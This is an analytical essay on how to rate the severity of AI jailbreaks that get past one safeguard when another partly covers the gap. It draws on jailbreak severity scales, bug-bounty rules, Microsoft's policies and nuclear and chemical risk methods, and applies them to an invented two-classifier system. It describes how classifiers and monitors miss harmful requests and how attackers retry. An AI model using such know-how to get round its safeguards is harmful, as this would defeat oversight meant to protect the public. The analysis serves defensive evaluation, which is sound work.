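The wider baseline better measures how much one jailbreak adds to what attackers can already do. However, it lets each developer cite the others' weak safeguards to justify calling its own gap minor, much as two classifier teams in one company could cite each other's coverage. The narrower baseline avoids this, but it gives high ratings to jailbreaks that make little difference to a well-informed attacker.

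### Where another safeguard can affect the score

None of the four axes measures the safeguards that remain after a bypass. Those safeguards can still change the score on every axis, but mostly in ways that don't reflect how much of the gap they cover.

A second safeguard reduces the capability gain to zero if it covers a gap completely, but hardly reduces it if the coverage is partial. If an output classifier stops every request that gets through a gap in the input classifier, attackers gain nothing and the finding is rated CJS-0. If it stops most of them, the assessor still has to score a single successful jailbreak, which is just as useful to the attacker after failed attempts. Anthropic's deduction for unreliable output doesn't lower the score here, because it takes expertise to recognise an exploit that looks right but won't work, whereas anyone can recognise a refusal, and Fable 5 notifies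 the user.

The effect on breadth depends on which requests the other safeguard stops. Suppose a jailbreak gets ten kinds of request past the input classifier, in equal numbers, and the output classifier stops 70% of those requests. If it stops seven kinds completely, an assessor could reasonably count the jailbreak as working on three. If it stops 70% of each kind, all ten still work some of the time, so breadth stays at ten.

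Partial coverage counts most naturally under ease of weaponization, because a safeguard that blocks many attempts forces the attacker to retry. But Anthropic scores this axis from the point where the attacker already has the recipe for the jailbreak. If the recipe is a general trick that works one time in twenty, the attacker still has to retry. Once someone adds a working version to the recipe, the next attacker may need only one attempt, so the safeguard no longer earns credit on this axis even though its coverage hasn't changed.

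The effort of finding the successful version counts under discoverability. Getting past two safeguards usually takes longer than getting past one, and a technique that takes months of specialist work to find scores 0. This credit lasts only until someone publishes the technique, which raises the score to its maximum. So the two axes on which another safeguard gets the most credit both depend on attackers not yet having shared what they know.

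FAR.AI's approach avoids having to assign each safeguard to an axis. The price of reliably breaking a complete product reflects all the safeguards the attacker faces, including any that work only in combination. But because the price covers the whole product, it doesn't show how much of the cost would remain if one classifier failed.

Offline monitoring has no obvious place on the scale. If an attack takes days and reviewers close the attacker's account after the first day, the attacker has to open more accounts, and that extra effort could lower the score for ease. But monitoring doesn't change anything CJS measures if the attacker needs only one answer.

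CJS has no counterpart to the Environmental metrics in CVSS. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, a newsletter article about Anthropic's June outline, makes a broader version of this criticism. The same jailbreak has very different consequences in a customer-service chatbot than in a model that can act on a company's production systems without supervision. The article recommends that the criteria account for what the jailbroken model can reach and do. It also predicts that organisations using the models will have to do much of the work of adjusting scores to local conditions, and that most won't do it, because most didn't with CVSS.

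### The invented gap on the CJS scale

To score the invented gap, suppose further that the 1,000 requests all seek help with cyberattacks, the answers are as good as an expert's, and the 50 requests in the gap cover many types of attack. Suppose also that the jailbreak technique is writing a request in the style of this family, that this takes no special skill, and that any successful answer will satisfy the attacker.

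Capability gain is then 4. Breadth is high because the output classifier's 30 blocks are spread over many types of attack and leave most types partly open. Discoverability is 0 while a trusted reporter keeps the technique secret, and rises to the full score once the technique is public.

Ease depends on how many attempts the attacker needs. Suppose the attacker knows about the family but not which of its 50 requests will succeed, and tries them in random order. If *s* of them get past the output classifier, the attacker needs an average of 51 ÷ (*s* + 1) attempts to get the first success. The first row below is the invented system, and the others show the same system with better output classifiers.

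| Requests stopped, of 50 | Coverage | Average attempts to first success | Chance of success within two attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 60% | 2.4 | 64% |
| 45 | 90% | 8.5 | 19% |
| 49 | 98% | 25.5 | 4% |
| 50 | 100% | No success | 0% |

At 60% coverage, most attackers succeed by the second try, which fits the June description of a jailbreak that scores high for ease. The output classifier therefore lowers the rating little, if at all. Once the technique is public, the gap scores at or near the top on every axis, so its total falls in or near the Critical band. If the technique were secret, the total would drop by the full value of the discoverability axis, with or without the output classifier.

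At 98% coverage, the attacker needs about 25 attempts, so ease should score low. The other three axes keep their scores if the assessor still considers the technique behind the one remaining request broad. More plausibly, the assessor would lower breadth too, since a single request can cover only one type of attack. Blocking that last request would then reduce the gap to CJS-0. The best safeguards can therefore lower the rating a lot, but much of the reduction depends on one request in 50, and on whether a test of 50 requests happened to include one that works.

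The offline monitor earns nothing, because a single answer is enough for this attacker.

### A floor that judgement can raise but not lower

Anthropic lets assessors raise the computed level if they think the scoring understates the real-world risk, but not lower it. Besides a single very dangerous output, Anthropic gives two examples of reasons to raise it. The developer may have no near-term mitigation, because the jailbreak exploits a fundamental ability of the model and a fix would take a long time. The jailbreak may also link with other open findings, making the combined risk materially worse.

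Because of the floor, a developer that calculates a High rating cannot publish Medium on the grounds that it trusts its other safeguards. The rating can still fall if the facts change. In the Log4Shell examples, the level falls when an assessor scores the same behaviour against today's tools. A developer could presumably also rescore a jailbreak after adding a safeguard and get a lower total for ease or breadth.

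One argument for this rule is that developers are the most likely to want a lower rating, and nearly all of them can name another safeguard. Adam Gleave leads FAR.AI, which tests models for many frontier developers before release. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, he writes that, in his experience, developers listen to people who report jailbreaks, but they contest severity, set their own timetables for fixes and don't promise to act on any particular finding. Gleave is a party to these disputes, and some of the findings may have deserved lower ratings. Still, an outside researcher can demonstrate a jailbreak much more easily than they can check a developer's account of its internal monitoring, so a rule that allowed discretionary reductions would favour the developer.

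The rule also prevents double counting. If the output classifier forces an attacker to retry many times, the score for ease is already lower. An assessor who then took off a level because "the output classifier stops most of it" would count the same blocks twice.

Resilient Cyber describes a proof that no finite set of AI guardrails can withstand every possible prompt. Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, published it in June 2026, extending Gödel's incompleteness theorems to guardrails. Adding another safeguard still leaves a finite set, so a developer can't honestly say that its remaining layers stop everything, or reduce a gap's severity rating to zero on that basis. The proof is a weak argument against smaller reductions because it doesn't establish how hard the remaining prompts are to find, and severity depends heavily on that.

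The first argument against the floor is that scoring systems err in both directions. Anthropic acknowledges that any method of scoring jailbreaks will be imperfect. If assessors can correct only the underestimates, published levels will be too high on average. Because the levels are exponential, an error of one level overstates the danger several times over. Anthropic plans to use the levels to decide how it responds, and for the most severe jailbreaks it promises to begin deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it has confirmed the severity. Hasty mitigations can hurt ordinary users by raising more false alarms, as the classifier that Anthropic trained after Amazon's report does. A government that acted whenever a jailbreak reached a fixed CJS level would also act too often.

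The floor may not even prevent assessors from using discretion. It binds the total, but the assessor chooses the four axis scores that go into it. An assessor who thinks the total is too high can lower an axis score by deciding that the jailbreak needs more skill than it first seemed to, or that two types of attack are one. Readers can't see the reason for that reduction. An open reduction with a written explanation would be easier to challenge.

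The asymmetry is especially clear when findings are linked. In the invented system, the developer could record the output classifier's failures as a separate open finding. Because 20 requests get past both classifiers, that finding links with the gap in the input classifier, and an assessor could cite the link as a reason to raise the level. The output classifier blocks the other 30 requests, but the assessor can't cite this as a reason to lower the level. CVSS lets analysts treat the output classifier as a defence or as part of a chain, but under the CJS floor only the chain can change the level after scoring.

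Raising the level in this case would be a mistake anyway, because linking the findings would count the same 20 requests twice. Capability gain already describes a successful jailbreak, and a jailbreak of this system succeeds only if the output classifier fails too. Anthropic's reason makes more sense for findings that contribute different parts of an attack, such as one jailbreak that gets a model to find vulnerabilities and another that gets it to write exploits for them.

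How much the floor penalizes a developer whose safeguards overlap depends on how much credit the other safeguard deserves. Anthropic specifies the ratio between levels only as "several times", but we can calculate a fair credit for any ratio. If harm is proportional to the number of requests that get through, each level is *k* times as serious as the one below, and the other safeguard has a conditional miss rate of *m*, then that safeguard reduces severity by log(1/*m*) ÷ log(*k*) levels.

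| Conditional miss rate | Credit if *k* = 3 | Credit if *k* = 5 | Credit if *k* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% (the invented system) | 0.8 levels | 0.6 levels | 0.4 levels |
| 10% | 2.1 levels | 1.4 levels | 1.0 level |
| 2% | 3.6 levels | 2.4 levels | 1.7 levels |

The output classifier in the invented system would not earn a full level at any of these ratios. So at around 60% coverage, the developer loses little deserved credit because of the floor, although a fraction of a level can matter if the total is close to a boundary. At 98% coverage, the developer may lose two or three levels, minus any credit already received through ease and breadth.

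These figures are the most a developer could claim. When attackers need many answers, such as to attack thousands of targets, harm is roughly proportional to the number of successful requests. But an attacker who needs only one answer, and can keep trying until they get it, gets the full benefit at any coverage short of 100%. Partial coverage should then get almost no credit, and the floor is right.

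A scale could keep the floor and still give credit for strong coverage by other safeguards. It would add an axis for coverage, scored only from tests on the requests that got past the first safeguard. The computed level would then include the credit, and outsiders could ask to see the tests. Developers still couldn't lower the level afterwards by citing safeguards they hadn't tested.

### The Frontier Model Forum's proposal

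The Frontier Model Forum also proposed a severity framework in November 2026. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, describes it as a CVSS-style system that grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. These criteria closely resemble the CJS axes of capability gain, breadth and ease of weaponization. None of them directly measures the protection that other safeguards provide, so under these criteria partial coverage could affect a rating only indirectly, as in CJS, through retries or a smaller range of tasks.

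The Frontier Model Forum can give a severity scale wider backing than a single developer can. Its early members were Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and its *Publications* page records that Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. Anthropic did not name OpenAI or Meta among its partners in drafting CJS. After the June outline, Resilient Cyber warned that the worst outcome would be for every developer to keep its own severity scale and every regulator to invent its own criteria, leaving users to translate between them. A common scale from the Forum would reduce that risk among its members, though they would still be rating their own products.

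The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025) covers three kinds of threat: help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, advanced cyberattacks, and dangerous autonomous behaviour by AI systems. Extending a scale like CJS to biology would take more than new examples, because Anthropic's test for capability gain emphasises whether the output is useful to experts and not only to novices. That emphasis is reasonable for cyberattacks, where novices can already download capable tools. For weapons of mass destruction, the Forum's concern is that AI could lower the barriers to developing them, and those barriers are highest for people with little training. A jailbreak that took a novice most of the way to a biological weapon could therefore be catastrophic even if a virologist would learn nothing from it.

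Partial coverage would also count for less on a biological scale if a few successful answers could cause mass casualties. The calculation above gives a classifier with a 2% conditional miss rate a credit of up to 3.6 levels, but it assumes that harm is proportional to the number of successful answers.

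## Rating only what gets past every safeguard: bug-bounty rules

Bug bounties for jailbreaks mostly avoid the question of how much a second safeguard reduces the severity of a gap in the first, because researchers attack the complete product and earn money only if it gives them harmful answers. A researcher who finds a gap in the input classifier earns nothing if the output classifier blocks every harmful answer that results. If it blocks only some, the reward depends on what still gets through.

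### The case for testing the whole system

A real attacker has to get past all the safeguards, so a test of the whole system measures what an attacker would get. Nobody has to estimate a conditional miss rate (how often one safeguard misses what another has missed), because if two classifiers fail on the same requests, harmful answers come out and the researcher earns the reward.

The results are also easy to verify. The researcher submits a prompt, the developer runs it, and someone grades the answers. A gap in a single classifier is harder to prove from outside, because a researcher whose request fails often can't tell which safeguard stopped it.

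Anthropic used the same reasoning to dismiss the launch-week hacker's claim about Fable 5. According to SecurityWeek, the company said that getting past the model's refusals doesn't disable its separate safeguards. After examining the hacker's examples, it said that some hadn't come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information that was already public. If that is right, the hacker had obtained nothing dangerous, and Anthropic could dismiss the claim without knowing how often the classifiers catch what refusal training misses. But this doesn't settle whether refusal training had a gap.

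Paying only for attacks that get past every safeguard also keeps the number of reports down. The input classifier in the invented example misses 5% of harmful requests, so a researcher with a script could produce thousands of misses, most of them variations on ones the developer already knows about.

### The first classifier bounties

Anthropic's *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program*, from August 2024, offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak of safeguards not yet released. To count as universal, a jailbreak had to get the model to answer a set number of specific harmful questions.

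Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a two-month bug bounty in which 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with prototype input and output classifiers. A universal jailbreak had to produce detailed answers to all ten forbidden queries, and nobody found one. The result is less impressive because the prototype also refused too many harmless requests to be practical.

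In February 2025, Anthropic ran a week-long public challenge with eight levels, each with a question about chemical weapons. Two days in, it announced $10,000 for the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. Four entrants passed. HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* describes one of the winning jailbreaks as universal and another as borderline-universal, while the other two entrants used several individual jailbreaks. Anthropic paid all four winners, for a total of $55,000.

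The challenge had 339 participants by Anthropic's count, and all of them got past the first question, which meant getting at least one answer past the classifiers. But 335 of them earned nothing, because the rules required much more than getting past every safeguard once.

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) gives the reason for this. The company expected that a non-expert trying to build a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. A jailbreak that works for one question wouldn't help them much. Anthropic acknowledged that its protection was weaker against threats that need only a little guidance. For those threats, a bounty that pays only for universal jailbreaks excludes findings that could matter a great deal.

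The winners each needed at least 33 hours, and 50 on average. After answering seven questions, they still needed at least three more hours of active work to answer the eighth. By May 2025, Anthropic's bounty paid $1,500 to $26,000, with more for better answers and broader jailbreaks. A researcher who earned the maximum for 50 hours of work would make $520 an hour.

Passing the challenge differed somewhat from defeating a deployed product. Anthropic kept the classifiers unchanged all week, but in normal operation it could investigate users who repeatedly triggered them and fix the weakness. Participants also had an automatic grader to check whether an answer was detailed enough, while someone making a weapon would have to find out by following the instructions.

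The safeguards could also affect an answer that passed. On the sixth question, where the pass mark was 4, successful jailbreaks averaged 6.0 for detail, compared with 9.6 for a model without safeguards. Anthropic thinks much of the difference is because participants moved on as soon as they passed, but it also found signs that jailbreaks make answers worse. In a bounty with a single pass mark, a barely adequate answer and a complete one count as the same finding.

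### Current terms

OpenAI's biology bounties use similar rules. *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) offered $25,000 for a single prompt that got ChatGPT agent to answer ten questions, and $10,000 to the first team that answered them all with several prompts. *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) cut the questions to five but required the prompt to work from a new chat "without prompting moderation". A prompt that produced all five answers but triggered moderation would apparently fail, so the rules count detection as a complete defense even if the attacker gets the answers.

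In July, OpenAI (2026) turned the bounty into an ongoing private programme and doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000. The programme covers GPT-5.6 and later frontier models. OpenAI may also pay smaller amounts for "partial wins".

Anthropic's biology programme has the same focus. In an earlier round, Anthropic (2025) offered up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks of unreleased classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In May 2025 it moved the participants to a new invitation-only programme for Claude Opus 4. It also began to accept reports of universal jailbreaks found on social media and other public platforms. The form on Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* page is for universal jailbreaks related to biological threats, so it has no obvious place for a technique that gets past one classifier but is blocked by the next.

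Anthropic's cybersecurity programme is more open to narrow findings. Since July 2026, the company has invited researchers to submit potential cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 through HackerOne, and the invitation doesn't require them to be universal. A gap that another safeguard fully covers would still be rated only CJS-0.

Many general bounties exclude jailbreaks. Anthropic's public security bounty covers infrastructure and code under its May 2026 policy, and the company asks people to email jailbreaks to a separate address. OpenAI (2026) opened a Safety Bug Bounty in March that also excludes jailbreaks. OpenAI may make exceptions for flaws that lead directly to user harm and have a specific fix, but not for jailbreaks that only make a model rude or produce information that is easy to find with a search engine.

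Google's bounty for AI products excludes jailbreaks, prompt injections and alignment issues. SecurityWeek quotes the company as saying a bounty isn't the right format for content-related issues, although Google still encourages people to report them. The programme pays up to $30,000 for the findings it covers, according to TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* also exclude harmful uses of an AI product that are already possible with other tools, such as finding a vulnerability that public analysis software can find. Anthropic made much the same argument about Amazon's finding in June.

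These general exclusions apply whether or not another safeguard covers the gap. Even a jailbreak that defeated every safeguard on a Google model would be out of scope. The exclusions therefore don't show that Google, OpenAI or Anthropic considers a covered gap minor. The biology bounties are much better evidence, because they pay for jailbreaks and base the reward on what the whole system lets through.

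The size of a reward is also weak evidence of severity, because companies set rewards partly to attract researchers, and people who can find serious flaws in software have other well-paid work. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports the new maximum for exceptional critical findings. That maximum is more than three times the reward for a universal biology jailbreak, which could conceivably contribute to mass deaths.

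### Microsoft's boundaries and defence-in-depth features

Microsoft has a published policy for a similar problem, deciding whether a reported flaw in Windows needs a security update. The company asks whether the flaw violates the goal or intent of a security boundary or security feature, and whether it is severe enough. If both answers are yes, Microsoft intends to release an update or guidance. Otherwise, by default, it considers the flaw for the next version of Windows.

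A security boundary separates code and data that have different levels of trust. One such boundary keeps ordinary programs from tampering with the kernel, the core of the operating system. Microsoft also intends to fix flaws in certain security features, such as BitLocker disk encryption, because it expects them to provide robust protection with no built-in limitations.

Defence-in-depth features add protection but may have limitations. One of them, address space layout randomization, makes it harder for attackers to predict where a program keeps things in memory. Microsoft says that bypassing such a feature "by itself does not pose a direct risk", because the attacker must also have found a flaw that affects a security boundary or must use some other technique, such as tricking a person. Microsoft therefore doesn't release security updates for these bypasses by default, although it may fix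 them in a later version.

This is probably the best argument for giving a covered gap a low priority, but it assumes a boundary behind the feature. If the developer of the invented system called both classifiers defence-in-depth features, it could postpone fixing both gaps, even though 20 requests get past the pair. Treating the two classifiers together as the boundary would make more sense. A request that only one of them misses would then be a defence-in-depth bypass, and a request that both miss would be a boundary violation.

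Another Microsoft rule supports a high rating when coverage is only partial. Under its severity classification for Windows, if a flaw can combine with by-design behaviour to produce a more serious kind of vulnerability, Microsoft rates the flaw as the more serious kind. The output classifier's misses are arguably by design, since the developer knows about them and has accepted them. By analogy, the gap in the input classifier should get the rating that fits the harmful answers that the gap and those misses together let through.

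Microsoft's severity classification for AI systems is less useful for this question. For attacks that manipulate a model's responses, Microsoft bases severity on the "resulting security impact". A prompt injection, in which an attacker's text takes control of a model's behaviour, is Critical if it lets the attacker steal another user's data without that user doing anything, and Important if the user has to click something. If an attack can only influence what the model writes, Microsoft calls it a "content-related issue" and assesses it separately under its responsible AI principles. Most jailbreaks fall into this category, however many safeguards they defeat.

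The same document rates a poisoned model, one that an attacker tampered with during training, as Low if only the attacker sees its output. That makes sense if attackers can only mislead themselves, but people who jailbreak a model for help with a weapon want the output so they can harm someone else.

### The invented gap in a bounty

Suppose the developer of the invented system runs a bounty like OpenAI's, with a fixed list of questions. A researcher has found the gap in the input classifier and can write any question in the style of the affected family. The input classifier will miss every question written this way, and the output classifier will let through 40% of them. For simplicity, suppose also that the output classifier's results on different questions are independent.

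The chance of getting all five answers is then 0.4⁵, or about 1%. It would be 0.07% with eight questions and 0.01% with ten. Without the output classifier, the researcher would get every answer and the top reward. Rewording the questions could improve these odds, but the output classifier still greatly reduces the expected reward, while it hardly changes the CJS rating.

| Rule | Result for the invented gap |
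|---|---|
| Biology-style bounty, five questions | About a 1% chance of the top reward; otherwise perhaps a partial award |
| General bounty that excludes jailbreaks | Nothing, with or without the output classifier |
| Microsoft's AI severity classification | Content-related issue, assessed separately |
| Windows criteria, with each classifier as a defence-in-depth feature | No security update by default |
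| Windows criteria, with both classifiers as one boundary | Security update, because 20 requests get past both |

The difference between CJS and the bounty comes from how many answers the attacker needs. The invented attacker needs only one, and 20 of the 50 known requests produce one. A five-question bounty would suit an attacker who needs five separate answers and can't do much with two. So the bounty's low reward would be reasonable for some weapons projects, but it would badly understate the risk from an attacker who wants a single dangerous exploit.

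Even a rule with no list of questions would have to specify whether the researcher is reporting a single request or a whole family of them, because the same gap could earn a reward or nothing depending on that choice. OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty requires prompt injections to work at least 50% of the time. If the developer applied that threshold here, the family would fail because only 40% of its requests get through, but any one of the 20 successful requests would qualify if it worked every time.

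### Gaps that are one failure away from mattering

Now suppose the output classifier stopped all 50 requests in the family. A researcher who found the gap in the input classifier would earn nothing for reporting it. The same technique might earn the top reward if the developer later loosened the output classifier, but until then the bounty would give nobody a reason to report it.

The rules can also encourage researchers to withhold what they know. Someone who gets past the input classifier but is stopped by the output classifier has half a jailbreak. Reporting it would probably earn nothing, but combining it with another researcher's other half could earn a share of $50,000. A researcher who wants the money therefore has a reason to keep quiet and keep working. Two researchers may each have half, and non-disclosure agreements may prevent them from finding out.

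Partial awards could reduce this problem if they rewarded getting past a single safeguard. OpenAI doesn't define a partial win in its biology bounty. Its 2025 rules had a second prize for getting the model to answer every question using several prompts, which suggests that a partial win meant a jailbreak that worked on fewer questions or needed more prompts. Either kind still has to get harmful answers out of the whole system.

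OpenAI does reward reports of gaps in single safeguards elsewhere. Its Safety Bug Bounty covers ways of evading account bans and bypassing controls on automated use, without requiring researchers to show that the model then produced anything harmful. Microsoft also offers bounties for many of its defence-in-depth features, including some whose bypasses it doesn't fix through security updates. Its practice shows that a company can pay for information about a weakness in one layer without promising an urgent repair.

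Bounties for gaps in single safeguards would attract more reports, but the developer could limit the cost by paying once for each family of requests. Anthropic already has a similar rule for ordinary software flaws. It pays one bounty for all vulnerabilities that share an underlying cause.

Another reply is that developers can learn about these gaps without paying for reports. When a bounty attempt fails, the developer can see in its logs that the input classifier passed the request and the output classifier blocked the answer, so it can find the gap even if the researcher never reports it. Anthropic planned something similar in 2025, when it said it would run its monitoring classifiers on bounty traffic to see how well they identified people bypassing its defences.

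This reply is strong for a company that hosts its own model, but the logs contain only what researchers try. Someone who hits the output classifier will usually switch to a different approach, because exploring the extent of the gap in the input classifier won't earn anything. The logs are also incomplete if the system stops at the first block, because the model never answers the blocked request and the output classifier has nothing to check. To also find gaps in the output classifier, the developer would have to replay blocked requests in a closed test system, let the model answer, and record what each classifier does.

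## Rating by the protection that remains: methods from reliability engineering

Nuclear regulators and chemical engineers closely study gaps that another safeguard fully covers, although a bounty pays nothing for them. Accidents in which every safeguard fails are rare, so regulators and engineers learn more from cases where one failed and the others held. They rate these cases by how bad the accident could have been and how much more would have had to go wrong to cause it.

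Reliability engineering methods can give a second safeguard much more credit than CVSS or CJS would, sometimes a hundredfold reduction in risk. But the safeguard has to qualify for that credit, and the output classifier in the invented example doesn't.

### Counting the remaining layers

Experts convened by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency developed the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) in 1990 to tell the public how serious an event was. The IAEA's *INES The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale User's Manual* (2009) describes seven levels, each about ten times as severe as the one below. Levels 4 to 7 are accidents, such as Three Mile Island (Level 5) and Chernobyl (Level 7). Levels 1 to 3 are incidents, and Level 0 is for events without safety significance.

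Most events at nuclear sites harm nobody. They would all be Level 0 if assessors looked only at actual consequences, so assessors also rate the damage to defence in depth. A rating based on that damage can't go above Level 3, because the event made an accident more likely but didn't cause one. CJS has no such ceiling, so a public jailbreak can get the top rating before anyone has used it to cause harm.

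For research reactors, fuel plants and reactors that are shut down, the rating takes four steps:

1. Identify the worst consequences that were physically possible if every relevant safety provision had failed.
2. Count the independent safety layers that remained.
3. Look up the basic rating in the table below.
4. Consider raising it by one level for additional factors, such as a common-cause failure.

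| Remaining safety layers | Worst case Level 5–7 | Worst case Level 3–4 | Worst case Level 1–2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 or 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

A safety layer should generally fail only about once in every 100 times it is needed. Much of the IAEA's guidance on counting layers concerns what they share. Two warning instruments that act through a single interlock (a device that blocks an unsafe action) count as one layer. Two pumps count as two layers if each can do the whole job, unless both depend on one support system that has no backup. Surveillance counts only if someone also has the means to correct the problems it finds.

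Under these rules, the two-stage classifier system that Anthropic has described would count as one layer, because the powerful classifier runs only on the exchanges that the probe flags.

A common-cause failure can raise the rating because it reveals a weakness in layers that haven't failed yet. In one of the IAEA's worked examples, an overvoltage caused a reactor to lose power in two of its four safety trains (duplicate sets of safety equipment). The remaining emergency cooling was more than sufficient, and the basic rating was Level 1. Investigators then found that the same overvoltage could easily have disabled the backup power units in all four trains. That finding raised the rating to Level 2.

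In another example, a pipe that supplies emergency cooling water had a very small leak. A complete break would have had a basic rating of Level 2. The pipe had only leaked, so the rating fell by one level, but it went back up because the other emergency pipes had similar defects.

All additional factors together, including bad procedures and a poor safety culture, can add only one level to the rating, and assessors must not add that level for a shared failure that the basic rating already includes. One level is sometimes far too little. Suppose a plant has three layers of protection that each fail once in 100 demands. If they fail independently, all three fail together once in a million demands. If a shared cause disables all three once in 1,000 demands, an accident is about a thousand times as likely, which would be three levels on a scale where each level represents a tenfold increase.

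In the invented AI system, one level would be about right. If the two classifiers failed independently, 2.5 of the 1,000 harmful requests would get past both (5% of 5%). In fact 20 do, eight times as many.

To rate the invented gap with the table, suppose the worst misuse would be as bad as a nuclear accident in the first column. The input classifier has failed for this family of requests. The output classifier misses 40% of the family, about forty times the failure rate that the IAEA expects of a layer, and the monitor reviews conversations only after the attacker has the answer. Neither counts as a layer, so no layers remain and the rating is Level 3. Counting the output classifier as a layer would still give Level 3, because the rating is the same with one remaining layer as with none. Even together, the two classifiers let through 2% of harmful requests, so they amount to roughly one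 layer.

For operating reactors, IAEA uses other tables, which also account for whether anything tested the weakened protection. When protection against an expected kind of event is barely adequate, the rating is Level 3 if such an event occurs and Level 2 otherwise. When the protection is inadequate, the rating is Level 3 even if no such event occurs, because only luck prevented an accident. For a public chatbot, harmful requests are an expected event. Under CJS, by contrast, keeping a jailbreak secret reduces its discoverability score to zero, even if little would stop an attacker who found it.

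### Layer of Protection Analysis

Chemical engineers not only count layers of protection but also estimate how often each one fails. Several companies developed Layer of Protection Analysis (LOPA) in the 1990s, and Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026), in *Key Issues after 30 Years of Implementing LOPA*, think engineers have probably done several million of these analyses since. Bridges and Dowell were the 2001 LOPA textbook's principal authors, and much of the new paper is about how people misuse the method.

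An analysis follows one accident scenario from an initiating event, such as a loss of cooling water, to the harm it could cause. The team estimates how often the initiating event happens, then multiplies this by each layer's probability of failure on demand:

Accident frequency = initiating event frequency × failure probability of layer 1 × failure probability of layer 2 × …

A layer's risk reduction factor is 1 divided by its failure probability, so a layer that fails once in 100 demands reduces the risk a hundredfold. The estimates are usually accurate only to the nearest power of ten.

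These layers make an accident, such as a fatal explosion, less frequent but not less severe. Primatech's *Layers of Protection Analysis*, an article from a safety consultancy, describes the result as a severity level and a frequency, for example severity level 2 at once in 10,000 years. A chemical engineer would therefore usually account for the second safeguard by lowering the likelihood rating and keeping the severity rating the same, then ask whether the company can tolerate that combination.

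*The Layer of Protection Analysis (LOPA) method* (Frederickson, 2002) reproduces an example from a draft of IEC 61511, an international safety standard. In the example, high pressure in a chemical reactor could rupture a column, release flammable vapour and cause a fatal fire. The team considers two possible causes.

| | Cooling water fails | Steam control loop fails |
|---|---|---|
| Initiating events per year | 0.1 | 0.1 |
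| Controls on ignition sources | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Process control system | 0.1 | No credit |
| Alarm and operator response | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Restricted access to the area | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Relief valve | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Fires that could kill, per year | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1 million |

The process control system gets credit when the cooling water fails, because it can shut off the steam, but not when its own steam control loop fails, because that failure starts the accident. Primatech notes that a safeguard may count as a layer in one hazard scenario but not in another. Similarly, an output classifier could deserve credit for one gap in the input classifier but not for another.

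The team was also cautious about relying on good track records. Its staff had never seen a failure that would disable the temperature control, but they still assigned the control system a failure probability of 0.1, the lowest the draft allowed for such a system.

#### Which layers qualify

The draft standard requires an independent protection layer to reduce the risk at least tenfold and be available at least 90% of the time. The layer must also be specific to the hazard, independent of the other layers, dependable and open to regular testing. Purdue University teaches the same tenfold minimum.

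UK guidance written after the 2005 explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot, *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, explains these conditions in more detail. A complete layer has to detect the danger, determine what to do and act in time, without help from another layer. A sensor that sets off an alarm is therefore only part of a layer. If two proposed layers share a sensor, valve or human operator, the simplest form of LOPA doesn't credit them separately. More detailed versions accept "sufficient" independence, but the team has to show it by examining how each part could fail.

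Where two layers could fail from the same cause, Primatech recommends taking credit for only one. The cautious choice is the less reliable layer. For example, if an emergency vent fails once in 100 demands and a relief valve once in 1,000, but they don't operate independently, the team can claim a hundredfold reduction for the vent and nothing for the valve. Treating them as independent and multiplying the two would give a 100,000-fold reduction.

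Bridges and colleagues are stricter and say that analysts can't use LOPA at all if the layers aren't independent. Analysts then need an event tree or a fault tree, diagrams that trace combinations of failures and can include the probability that one layer fails given that another already has. The paper describes companies that avoid this work by counting one safety system as two. The system has two sensors and two valves but a single logic unit that connects them. Treating it as two independent systems makes the failure probability look lower, because the calculation leaves out the shared unit and anything else that could disable both halves.

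Analysts also can't count the same work group twice in a scenario, even if different members perform the two checks. A developer that has one team build both classifiers from the same examples might be making a similar mistake.

Bridges and colleagues also object to taking failure rates from a handbook. Studies at several companies found that pressure relief valves failed on between 0.1% and 2% of demands. But about 1% to 4% of the time, workers had accidentally left a separate valve on the same pipe closed, even when it was tagged to be kept open, and the relief valve can't relieve pressure through a blocked pipe. The committee behind a 2015 guidebook therefore decided that sites with such pipes should assume a 10% failure probability until they had audited their own error rate or installed something more reliable. If a site's own tests give a worse result than the handbook, it has to use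 the test result.

#### The output classifier's credit

The invented output classifier misses 5% of all 1,000 harmful requests. Its risk reduction factor is therefore 1 ÷ 0.05, or 20, which is twice the tenfold minimum. An analyst who looked only at this figure would give the classifier credit.

Inside the reported gap, the classifier misses 20 of 50 requests, a failure probability of 40%. Its risk reduction factor there is only 2.5, so it gets no credit. It would have to stop at least 45 of the 50 to reach the minimum factor of 10. The shortfall probably isn't due to chance in which requests were tested. If the 50 were a random sample of the family, a 95% confidence interval for the miss rate would run from about 26% to 55%, and even a 26% miss rate gives less than a fourfold reduction in risk.

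| Treatment of the output classifier | Harmful answers per 1,000 requests |
|---|---|
| Credit at its overall miss rate | 2.5 |
| Credit at its miss rate inside the gap | 20 |
| No credit | 50 |

An event tree would give 20, the correct number for this test. Using the overall miss rate makes the system look eight times safer than it is. Giving no credit makes it look 2.5 times more dangerous than it is, a smaller error and a safer one.

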